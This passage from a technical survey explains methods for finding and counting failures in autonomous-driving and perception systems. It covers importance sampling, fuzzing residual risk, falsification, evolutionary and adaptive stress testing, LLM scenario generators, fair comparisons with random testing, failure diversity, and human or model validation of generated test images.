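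Such a network is hard to train because most moments of driving involve almost no danger. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network according to the rewards that follow its actions, and the few informative moments get lost among the rest. The study's "dense" version deletes the moments in which a crash is not a realistic prospect and joins the remaining ones together. In a first trial, the team rewarded the network only for causing crashes. The network learned to cause them with the dense method, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but not with the ordinary method, which used all the data.

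A network that only causes crashes is poorly suited to estimating their rate, as the half-the-time detector showed. To estimate the rate, the team changed the reward to penalise crashes that have large weights, because a few such crashes can dominate the estimate.

The main check used a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway. The team ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million with the trained traffic. At the reported rates, that means about 37 crashes in ordinary traffic and about 10,000 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test, as did the rates for each type of crash. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout. This is much better evidence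 than the braking study could offer, but with only about 37 crashes to compare against, the check could not have detected an estimate that was 10% too low.

In one variant, the network gathered its own training data. Crashes became more frequent as training went on, but the finished system underestimated the crash rate. The final version uses a fixed policy to gather training data instead.

The team also put a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Reaching that precision with natural traffic would take 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. That is too many to run, so there was no known failure rate to check the track estimates against.

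The study covers traffic and road layout but not weather, so its rate, like the estimate in the earlier example, omits any crash that happens only in fog or glare. Feng and colleagues suggest that the method could include weather given enough data on it.

### Searches that keep learning

Importance sampling can still work when the search adapts, provided the team knows the q from which each test was drawn. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoid most of the difficulty by letting their sampler learn for ten rounds, then freezing it and measuring the rate with new runs. Other methods of estimating risk assume that the search never changes, and their estimates can be badly wrong when it does.

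The best measurements of this effect come from fuzzing ordinary software with random or malformed input. When a tester has found no bugs, the residual risk is the probability that the next input will trigger one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this risk the way ecologists estimate the chance of finding a new species. Each piece of code counts as a species, and each test is a sample that may contain several. The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of pieces of code reached exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 random tests have reached five pieces of code exactly once each, the next test has roughly a 0.5% chance of reaching new code. The framework also counts a new bug as a kind of new species, so the chance of finding one can be no higher than the chance of finding any new species.

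The method assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. Many fuzzers instead save the inputs that reach new code and build later tests from them, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises as testing goes on, an effect called adaptive bias. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop testing when the true risk was still far above the acceptable limit, and would need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach it.

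Over the first 48 hours of a campaign that *STADS* describes, the bias was obvious but shrank with time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing a correction from ecologists, who face a similar problem when they find one animal and then search nearby for more. Their Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each observation by its probability of entering the sample, which is close to the p/q idea. The paper also points out that testers have an advantage over ecologists because they can compare predictions with results while the campaign is still running.

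Reliable corrections have proved difficult. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight real programs. One, called Reset, underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by about 2,600. The other two typically overestimated it, one by a factor of about 70 and the other, the paper's own method, by about 33. The paper's method accounts for how one test often reaches many connected pieces of code at once. Overestimates waste testing time, but an underestimate can lead a team to release unsafe software.

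These programs were software such as image libraries and databases, so the size of the bias in a search for driving failures is unknown. But such a search has the same cause of bias, because it also builds new tests from old results. Even a perfect estimate would give only the chance that the next test finds something new, and calculating a failure rate on the road would still require p and q.

### Many rare faults or one common one

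A team that can't fix every failure it finds has to decide which to fix. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing software by how often the software would fail after the testers had fixed what they found. Debug testing looks for failures where the tester expects them, while operational testing draws inputs at the frequencies of real use.

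Their model divides a program's failures into regions, each of which a single fix removes. Let rᵢ be the probability that an input in real use falls in region i, and dᵢ the probability that a debug test does. After T tests, region i is still there with probability (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, so the expected failure rate after fixing is

Σ rᵢ (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ.

In operational testing, dᵢ equals rᵢ, so testers are most likely to find the faults that users would meet most often.

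In one example, a program has one region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five with 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. A debug tester runs one test aimed at each region. It is certain to hit the five small regions but has only a 1% chance of hitting the large one. Fixing the faults it finds lowers the expected failure rate to only 0.0099. (The paper's table prints 0.0010, which must be a slip, because the large region survives 99% of the time.) Fixing the large fault alone would have lowered the rate to 0.005.

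The contrast is sharper if the tester has an even chance of hitting each small region. Debug testing then finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests, but it has only a 4.1% chance of reducing the failure rate to 0.01, compared with 5.8% for operational testing. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging keeps succeeding and the software hardly improves. In the braking example, suppose a guided search finds 50 separate failures, each occurring once in ten million drives. Fixing all of them lowers the failure rate of 0.0007 by 0.000005, or less than 1%, while fixing glare lowers it by more than two thirds.

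Hunting for rare faults can still be worthwhile. In the example with even chances, debug testing left a lower failure rate on average, 0.0124 against 0.0144. Rare faults can also add up. In another of the paper's examples, one fault has a rate of 0.001 and 19 others have rates of 0.0001 each, so the 19 rare faults together cause nearly twice as many failures as the first. Debug testing that is good at finding the first fault but poor at finding the others gives the lower failure rate after 400 tests. Operational testing overtakes it after about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 the failure rate is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing.

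Operational testing will hardly ever find a failure in a system that already fails very rarely, and Frankl and colleagues see debug testing as the only hope of improving such a system further. They add that debug testing cannot demonstrate how reliable the resulting system is. Their model also assumes that each fix removes a whole failure region and creates no new failures. This assumption is doubtful for a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

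A more basic objection is that the model counts all failures equally. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that consequences vary greatly from one bug to another, and suggest applying the analysis separately to each level of severity. Importance sampling can take severity into account directly. The team replaces fail(x) with a harm score h(x) and estimates the expected harm per drive as

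(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Feng and colleagues similarly used their weights to estimate the vehicles' closing speed at impact.

Severity can change which failure the team should fix first. Suppose the car hits pedestrians at full speed in fog but at walking pace in glare, and the team gives each fog collision a severity score of 10 and each glare collision a score of 1. Fog then causes 0.0002 × 10 = 0.002 units of harm per drive and glare causes 0.0005, so the team should fix the fog failure first even though glare causes more collisions. If the team scored fog collisions at 2, fog would cause 0.0004 units of harm per drive, and glare would come first again.

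## How search programs find failures, and whether they beat random testing

Search programs differ in how they score a test and how they use the score to choose the next scene. Four mechanisms are common, and some tools combine them.

### Falsification: lowering a score

Falsification tools need a number that separates a near miss from a comfortable pass, and they derive it from the specification. Suppose the braking car must always stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian. In signal temporal logic, the rule is "always, gap(t) ≥ 1". Its score, known as robustness, is

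ρ = min over all times t of (gap(t) − 1).

A score of 0.4 means the car obeyed the rule with 40 centimetres to spare, and a negative score means it broke the rule. An "eventually" rule takes the largest value over time instead of the smallest, "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.

An optimiser then searches for the scene with the lowest score. The table shows one round, with invented numbers, in which the search can change the fog density and the sun's height.

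| Scene | Fog density | Sun height | Smallest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 30° | 2.6 m | 1.6 |
| More fog | 0.5 | 30° | 2.1 m | 1.1 |
| Lower sun | 0.4 | 20° | 2.4 m | 1.4 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 20° | 1.2 m | 0.2 |

The optimiser tries a small change in each parameter. Both changes lower the score, so it combines them, and the gap shrinks by 1.4 metres, twice the sum of their separate effects. The next round starts from this new scene. If another step in the same direction makes the car stop 0.7 metres from the pedestrian, the score is −0.3 and the search has found a counterexample.

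A search that accepts only lower scores can get stuck at a scene that scores lower than all its neighbours but doesn't cause a failure. Many optimisers therefore occasionally accept a higher score or restart from a different scene.

A flat score is a harder problem because it gives the optimiser no direction to search in. If the detector fails only when the sun is within two degrees of one angle, every scene outside that band may score about the same. This is a particular risk with perception, because a detector can miss an object in some frames without changing what the car does. A team can add an internal signal to the score, such as the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present, which may start to fall before the car's behaviour changes.

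Rules that combine several requirements also cause trouble, because their scores can compare margins in different units. If the car must keep 1 metre away and never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, the score is the lower of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second squared. Measuring the gap in centimetres would multiply its margin by 100, and the search might then try to break the braking limit instead. Teams have to put the margins on a common scale, and the scale they choose affects which failures they find.

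### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search works on a population of scenes at once, with each scene represented as a list of numbers called genes. Tessolve's *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), a set of slides on testing a drone's obstacle avoidance, describes a test as a list of obstacles, each with genes for properties such as width and rotation.

For the braking camera, the genes could be fog density, sun height and clothing. The program simulates every scene in the population and gives each one a higher fitness the closer the car came to the pedestrian. *Selection* keeps the fittest scenes as parents. *Crossover* mixes the genes of two parents. For example, a scene with dense fog and a high sun can be crossed with one that has light fog and a low sun to produce a scene with dense fog and a low sun. *Mutation* makes a small random change, such as moving the sun by two degrees.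 The new scenes replace the least fit old ones, and the cycle repeats.

The population tends to fill up with slight variations on its most dangerous scene, so designers add a diversity objective. In the drone example, fitness measures both the drone's distance from the obstacles and the test's novelty, which depends on how much its features (such as the obstacles' shapes and relative positions) differ from those of other tests. The program can then keep any scene that no other scene beats on both objectives.

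The method needs many simulations. According to Tessolve, 1,000 fitness calculations take about 100 hours in a high-fidelity simulator, 1.5 hours in a simpler one and 65 seconds with a neural network that predicts the distance. The network's predictions can be wrong, so a team still has to run promising tests in the high-fidelity simulator.

Searches that control other road users may also learn to cause unavoidable crashes, like the cut-ins that Chou and colleagues wanted to exclude. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use temporal logic to filter these out. Before another car changes lanes in front of the car under test, or brakes in front of it, it must leave a safe distance of

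d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5 metres,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars in metres per second. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds. If both travel at 20 metres per second, the safe distance is 9 metres. If the follower is doing 25, it rises to 32.5 metres, so a crash after a cut-in at 20 metres would count as the other driver's fault.

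Dynasto first trains a reinforcement learner to cause valid crashes by driving a second car near the system under test. An evolutionary search then replays those manoeuvres while varying the cars' starting positions, lanes and speeds. With the same number of tests, the two steps together found 60–70% more valid failures than the reinforcement learner alone. Both driving systems tested received exact positions and speeds instead of sensor data, so the gain applies to failures in traffic and may not carry over to perception errors.

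### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph.

The method describes the test as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action helps determine the next state. Here the agent plays the environment rather than the car. Its actions are disturbances, which in the crossing example are the pedestrian's accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. A probability model states how likely each disturbance is. The agent's task is to choose disturbances a₁, a₂, …, a_T that

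maximise log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T), subject to the run ending in failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the best sequence is the most probable one that ends in failure. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm falls with the square of the error, by 0.5 for an error of one standard deviation and by 4.5 for an error of three. Three consecutive errors of one standard deviation lower the logarithm by 1.5 in total, so they are about 20 (e³) times as likely as one error of three standard deviations followed by two perfect readings. If both sequences cause a crash, the agent should choose the three small errors.

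A reinforcement learner can't enforce a constraint directly, so designers use the reward to push it toward runs that end in failure. At each ordinary step, the agent receives log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance it chose. It receives 0 when it reaches a failure and a large penalty, −α, if the run ends without one. Without the penalty, the agent would maximize its reward by not disturbing the car.

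Koren and colleagues compared two ways of finding disturbances that cause collisions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spends most of its simulations on the branches that have done best so far. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The reinforcement learning method found more likely collisions than tree search and used fewer simulator calls.

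"Likely" here means likely under the probability model. In the crossing study's model, pedestrians on average hold their course, whatever the approaching car does. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work.

### Stress testing lidar in the rain

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied the method to perception. They added simulated rain to the lidar data from 123 clear-weather, 20-second scenes in nuScenes, a set of recordings from real drives. The rain model removes some points, shifts others and adds false reflections from drops in the air. The system they tested used a neural network to detect vehicles, a tracker to follow them from scan to scan and a second network to predict where they would go.

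A tracking failure meant the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant the system's five most confident forecasts of a vehicle's final position were all wrong by more than 15 metres. Failures that also occurred without rain did not count. For each scene, tree search and random search each had up to 2,000 attempts to find a likely sequence of disturbances that caused a failure. The table shows the share of scenes in which each succeeded.

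| Rainfall | Failures counted | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5–15 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 5–15 mm/h | Prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The guided search found failures in about twice as many scenes as random search in heavy rain, but its lead in lighter rain was much smaller. It also took 90 minutes per scene, while random search took 60. In 90 minutes, random search could have made about 3,000 attempts instead of 2,000. If the probability of finding no failure in a scene after 2,000 random attempts is s, the probability after 3,000 is s^1.5. The extra attempts could therefore have raised random search's expected success rate to at most 35% in heavy rain and about 31% in each of the lighter-rain tests. It would reach these limits only if all scenes were equally hard. With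 equal time, the guided search would still lead in heavy rain, but its lead in lighter rain might disappear.

The guided search was also meant to find likely failures, and in the prediction test its failures were likelier than those random search found. A third method in the study, which deletes the lidar points that matter most to the detector, shows why likelihood matters. It caused failures in 69.1% of scenes, more than either of the others, but it removed an average of 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with less than 0.1% for the searches that used rain. Delecki and colleagues consider such concentrated losses unlikely on a real road.

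In one failure, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left began to drive straight ahead. With the simulated rain, the system predicted that this vehicle would turn right, across the car's path. That prediction could make a car brake unnecessarily, but the study did not test this. It replayed recorded data instead of running closed-loop tests, so all its results are component failures.

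### Language-model agents

The first three mechanisms vary parameters that an engineer has chosen, but language models can also propose the scenario itself. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from NHTSA's crash reports about automated vehicles. One language-model agent rewrites a report's crash description to suit the simulator, and another turns it into settings such as speeds and gaps. A third adjusts the settings based on the test result, for example to bring the cars closer together.

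This can introduce conditions that a standard list of tests leaves out, such as roadworks, but the simulator still limits the search space. Parashar and Fan kept 235 of 2,295 crashes, because many descriptions were redacted and they allowed only vehicles going straight or turning. They sorted these crashes into 20 groups and generated one scenario for each. The scenarios exposed some failures in a simple rule-based driver.

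In Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, several programs share the work of the search. Their system, CREAD, has three components that they call agents:

- The orchestrator chooses which scenario to build on, favouring those that have produced severe or unusual failures.
- The perception fuzzer uses a language model to fill in the traffic and a condition such as fog or dusk. The simulator runs the scenario twice, once with correct perception and once with errors that stand in for the condition, such as a wrong position or speed.
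- The validator compares the two runs and reports a violation if the errors made the driving much worse. This spares the team from defining correct driving separately for each scenario.

The agents share their results through a store called a blackboard, so each test can influence the next. To measure what this adds, Gu and colleagues also ran the fuzzer alone, and the fuzzer with the validator but without the blackboard and orchestrator.

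| Configuration | Highway: failures per 100 scenarios | Highway: collision rate | Roundabout: failures per 100 scenarios | Roundabout: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents, collaborating | 52 | 13.0% | 52 | 15.7% |
| Fuzzer and validator, separate | 14 | 2.0% | 58 | 11.5% |
| Fuzzer alone | 12 | 0.8% | 38 | 6.8% |

Collaboration raised the number of failures on the highway from 14 to 52 per 100 scenarios. (Gu and colleagues call these collision-causing scenarios, although their failure categories also include near misses and leaving the lane.) At the roundabout, the collaborating agents found fewer failures than the separate ones, 52 against 58 per 100 scenarios, but had a higher collision rate. Each configuration ran for only 50 iterations per environment. If each iteration tested one scenario, the roundabout figures are 26 and 29 failures out of 50, a difference that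 could easily be chance. The highway figures would be 26 and 7, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

The study is weak evidence about perception, because the simulator has no cameras or lidar and a fixed set of rules drives the car. It also has no random baseline, so a program that picked fog, dusk and traffic settings at random might have done as well as the language model.

### Equal budgets

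Whether guided search beats random testing depends heavily on how fair the comparison is. In 2023 Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, a search based on reinforcement learning, found more violations than random testing in the driving simulator CARLA. They tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives using camera and lidar data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same four-hour time limit per run but twice as many runs, 20 for each method on each of three routes.

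Giamattei and colleagues found that the original software had a setting that changed how it detected collisions. Under the default value, random testing didn't use the simulator's collision sensors. It counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, so it missed many collisions in which the distance stayed slightly above zero. MORLOT counted every collision that a sensor detected. The table shows the average number of violations per run before and after Giamattei and colleagues corrected the setting.

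| Route | MORLOT | Random, default setting | Random, corrected setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the same oracle for both methods, the advantage vanished. The supposed benefit of guidance had come from a difference in counting.

MORLOT also had little chance to learn. It stored its experience in a table with one row for each situation, defined by 19 measurements such as speeds and positions. It recorded these so precisely that it almost never met the same situation twice. It also tried to violate six requirements at once, prioritizing the one with the highest reward among those it had not yet violated. After violating the easy ones, it spent the rest of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs, which neither method managed in any run. Combined scores in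 falsification cause a similar problem, because the scale of the numbers determines what the search works on.

To improve reinforcement learning's chances, Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations, and limited the goal to making TransFuser hit the vehicle in front. This version caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left turn.

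The left-turn result shows how a reasonable reward can lead a search away from failures. The agent controlled the vehicle in front and received a small reward at every step for getting closer to TransFuser and a huge one for a collision. It learned to steer to reduce the distance, but on the left turn this rarely led to a crash. Random actions tended to cancel out, so the vehicle went nearly straight, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, where TransFuser drove into it.

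Guided search beat random testing in *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests a self-driving car's path planner rather than its perception. Random inputs exposed 4 bugs in seven hours, while the guided tool found 10. Random testing found nothing new after the third hour, but the guided tool kept finding different bugs until the end, so a shorter experiment would have missed part of the difference. A learned search also needs time to learn. In the TransFuser tests, the neural network did no better than random testing for the first 50 minutes, while it was still mostly exploring.

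### A random generator that won

The 2025 drone-testing competitions make a good case for combining random testing with engineering knowledge. The UAV Testing Competition's *Competition Overview* invites entrants to use search-based techniques to place obstacles in the path of a drone that steers by vision. A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) explains that the scoring rewards small clearances and variety among the tests.

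A pseudo-random generator was the overall winner of both 2025 competitions. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) observe that two obstacles are enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path that takes it close to both. Their program places the first obstacle across the planned route and the second at right angles to it, then draws some of the dimensions and positions at random. At the competition held at the software-testing conference ICST (2025), it competed against tools that included one using reinforcement learning.

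The program also screens its tests by running each layout in a simplified simulator, about ten times faster than the full one, and passing on only those that appear dangerous. Tessolve's figures, which work out at 6 minutes for a full simulation and 5.4 seconds for a simplified one, give a sense of how much time screening can save. If one random layout in 50 is dangerous, finding one takes an average of 300 minutes in the full simulator. Screening 50 layouts takes 4.5 minutes, and confirming the dangerous one brings the total to 10.5. This assumes that the simplified simulator makes no errors. One false alarm for every real failure would raise the total to only 16.5 minutes, but any failure that the simplified simulator missed would never reach the full one.

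The winning method didn't learn from its results, but Shrinah and Eder had built their understanding of the drone's planner into the layouts. The screening also achieved much of what a guided search achieves by trial and error. This approach works best when engineers already have a good idea of what makes the system fail. They less often have that understanding of how a neural network responds to light and clothing.

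Learned tools have a clearer record at the easier task of sorting existing tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) tested four tools on ordering simulated driving tests so that failing ones would run early. On the main measure, random order scores 0.50, and a score of 0.80 means that the average failing test comes about a fifth of the way through the list. The four tools scored 0.62, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.80. With the best one, the first failure came after an average of 52 seconds of simulation, compared with 146 seconds in random order. However, the tool that scored 0.78 produced a valid order in only 14.5% of attempts, and the scores leave out failed attempts.

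No large, neutral comparison of failure-search methods seems to exist yet. *Drivora* (2026) offers a common test bench with 12 driving systems, but leaves a comprehensive evaluation of testing techniques to future work.

The mixed results make sense if guidance is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of failure per test by a larger factor than it raises the time per test. When one scene in ten fails, random testing finds a failure in about ten tests on average, so guidance can save little time. When only one in 10,000 fails, a 90% chance of finding at least one failure requires about 23,000 random tests, which would take 96 days on one machine at 6 minutes each. Guidance could save most of that time, but only if near misses lead the search towards the failure, which they did not do on TransFuser's left turn.

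### Counting different failures

Even with equal budgets and the same oracle, a count of failures can mislead, because a developer learns little from repeated crashes of the same kind. On the straight and right-turn routes, the neural network that doubled the number of collisions had mostly learned one way to cause them. It drove the vehicle in front into obstacles on the right, which left that vehicle's rear in TransFuser's lane.

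In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) consider similar failures unhelpful for this reason, and they scored entrants on diversity. In this annual contest, each tool designs roads to make a simulated car leave its lane. The organisers describe each failure by two features of the road (its sharpest bend and the number of directions it covers) and two of the driving (how much the steering varied and how close the car kept to the edge of the lane). They divide each feature's range into ten intervals, giving a map of 10,000 cells, and count failures in the same cell only once. A tool's score is the number of cells it fills in a run, divided by the number that all the tools together filled across all their runs.

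In 2023 the tool that found the most failures also filled the most cells. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reported a different result for the following year. Each tool had three hours per run with each of two drivers: BeamNG.AI, which receives the exact shape of the road from the simulator, and Dave-2, a neural network that steers using camera images.

| Tool | BeamNG.AI: failures per run | BeamNG.AI: diversity | Dave-2: failures per run | Dave-2: diversity |
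|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 |

In tests of BeamNG.AI, OptAngle found three to four times as many failures as the other programs, but its failures were the least varied, and it came last overall. CRAG won because of its results on Dave-2, the only one of the two drivers with a learned perception system. The failure counts for the two drivers are not comparable because BeamNG.AI drove faster and the failure thresholds differed. At least 85% of the car had to be outside the lane for BeamNG.AI to fail, compared with 10% for Dave-2.

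Half of the 2024 diversity score came from the map. For the other half, the organisers sorted all the failures into K clusters of similar ones and measured two things. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a tool has at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly the tool's failures are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K) / log₂ K,

where p_j is the share of the tool's failures that fall in cluster j and an empty cluster adds nothing. Suppose there are four clusters. A tool with 100 failures, split 97, 1, 1 and 1, has full coverage but an entropy of only about 0.12. A tool with 12 failures, three in each cluster, has an entropy of 1. Entropy says nothing about the number of failures, so the second tool would score the same with only one failure per cluster.

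These scores depend on the features the organisers chose. On a map of road shapes, a failure in fog and one in bright sun would fall in the same cell if the road and the driving were alike. The scores are also relative to what the competing tools found, so a tool could fill every known cell even if all the tools had missed a whole class of failures.

Humeniuk and colleagues group failures by turning each crash into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and clustering the sequences. This reduced about 200 failures per driving system to about 12 patterns, few enough for an engineer to inspect one by one.

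Even these patterns may not be separate faults. Crashes with different events can share a cause, such as a detector that reacts late to anything entering from the side, while similar crashes can have different causes. In Frankl and colleagues' model of debugging, failures belong together if a single fix removes them all. A team can test this by retraining the detector to correct one failure and then rerunning the others, although retraining can also make unrelated failures appear or disappear.

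## Checking whether a found failure counts: human judges and whole-system tests

Even after a team removes duplicates, its list of failures may contain entries that should not count as failures. Suppose a search edits street photographs and reports that the braking camera's detector missed a pedestrian in one of them. The edit may have painted over the pedestrian, in which case the detector was right. Or the pedestrian may be plainly visible, but the car would have stopped anyway because the detector found them in the next frame. The team needs a reliable source of correct answers to rule out the first possibility, and it needs to test the detector together with the rest of the car to rule out the second.

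### Where the right answer comes from

A simulator stores the position of every object it places in a scene. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) used these positions to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their tool pairs detected objects with simulated objects of the same type, minimizing the total distance between paired objects, and counts any unpaired simulated object as missed.

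The simulator's object positions are exact, but the matching rule still affects the result. If Apollo detects a pedestrian but labels it a car, the tool records a missed pedestrian and a phantom car, even though the planner might brake either way. The simulator's list can also include objects that no sensor could see, such as a child behind a van, and the tester has to exclude them.

Real photographs have no correct labels unless people add them. DeepXplore avoided labelling by looking for inputs on which networks disagree. This method misses any error that all the networks share, which is a real risk if they were trained on the same pictures. When the networks disagree, the one that is wrong may not be the one the team plans to use.

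Another way to avoid labelling is to make a harmless change to the input and check that the answer stays the same. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *DeepTest* (2017) was an early use of this method on networks that steer from camera images. Adding fog to a photograph, for example, should leave the steering angle roughly unchanged. Larger rotations can change the correct angle, so *DeepTest* reported bugs only for changes that should barely affect it, such as rain, fog and small rotations.

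The tester also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests vehicles that share their sensor data, warns that requiring identical outputs causes many false alarms, because detected positions drift slightly. A looser tolerance misses some real errors.

*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic law into rules, including rules for changes to a scene that should affect the driving. For example, the car should slow down if a school bus with hazard lights appears. The tool edits the bus into a recorded drive and checks the speed that a driving network predicts. Fifteen licensed drivers judged whether the predicted driving was reasonable in 118 such tests.

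| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Rule reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Rule reported none | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers rejected about a third of the violations the tool reported, and the tool missed about 39% of those the drivers saw. In one disputed test, the tool added snow and the network kept its speed. This violated the rule, but the drivers thought the conditions were good enough. In another, the tool added a red light and the network slowed down. This satisfied the rule, but the drivers expected a full stop. The drivers' judgments are also an unreliable standard, since their agreement with one another scored only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

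A newer option is to use a second model as the judge. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images and uses another model of that kind to check the failures it finds. The judge first compares the altered input with the original and decides whether the original answer still holds, without access to the tested model's output, which could influence its decision. It confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures, and human labels on samples of the confirmed ones agreed with it in 88.8% to 94.6% of cases.

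We can't tell from those labels how many real failures the judge threw out. This matters because a judge may have the same weaknesses as the system under test. If neither can make out a pedestrian in fog, the judge will conclude that the edit removed the pedestrian and dismiss the failure. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to assess videos of robots at work and has the judge report its uncertainty, so a team could send doubtful cases to a person.

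### What people see in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 paid assessors to check the output of five test generators. The generators had started from an image of a handwritten 5, a house number 5 or a pizza and changed it until a classifier gave a different answer. Two assessors labelled each image or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed and answers from anyone who failed an obvious control question.

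An image counts as valid here if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. That label may differ from the image's original one, as the results for house numbers show.

| Generator | What it changes | Valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The code from which a network draws the image | 90% | 9% |
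| Feature Perturbations | Features inside the network that draws the image | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

Most of Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but few still showed a 5. If an image now shows a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the classifier is correct and the recorded failure is false. The problem was much smaller for pizza, where at least 83% of each generator's valid images kept their label.

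Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, which learn to reconstruct the classifier's training images and reject any image that they reconstruct badly. These agreed with people 78% of the time. They accepted every pizza image, including some that people said showed no real object, and rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, most of which people could read. Such a validator measures how closely an image resembles the training data, so in a search for driving failures it might discard valid but unusual images, such as the child in a dinosaur costume.

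*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) repeated the exercise with newer image generators and 364 assessors. The table tracks the failures found when the search made small changes with a diffusion model, a type of network used in many current image generators.

| Images | Reported failures | Valid | Valid, with original label | Share of reported failures |
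|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

On house numbers, making larger changes raised the number of reported failures from 66 to 95, but the number that were valid and kept their label fell from 15 to 4. A team that counted only reported failures would therefore have chosen the worse setting.

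Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) report in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that 79% of their method's images kept their label in a survey of human assessors, compared with 46% and 29% for two earlier methods. The evidence is thin. The survey had 20 usable responses, its design meant that the 46% was based on only four images, and agreement between the assessors was only fair. The survey covered everyday categories such as sharks and pizzas, but not the street scenes that the method also generates to make an object detector fail.

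### Why searches collect bad images

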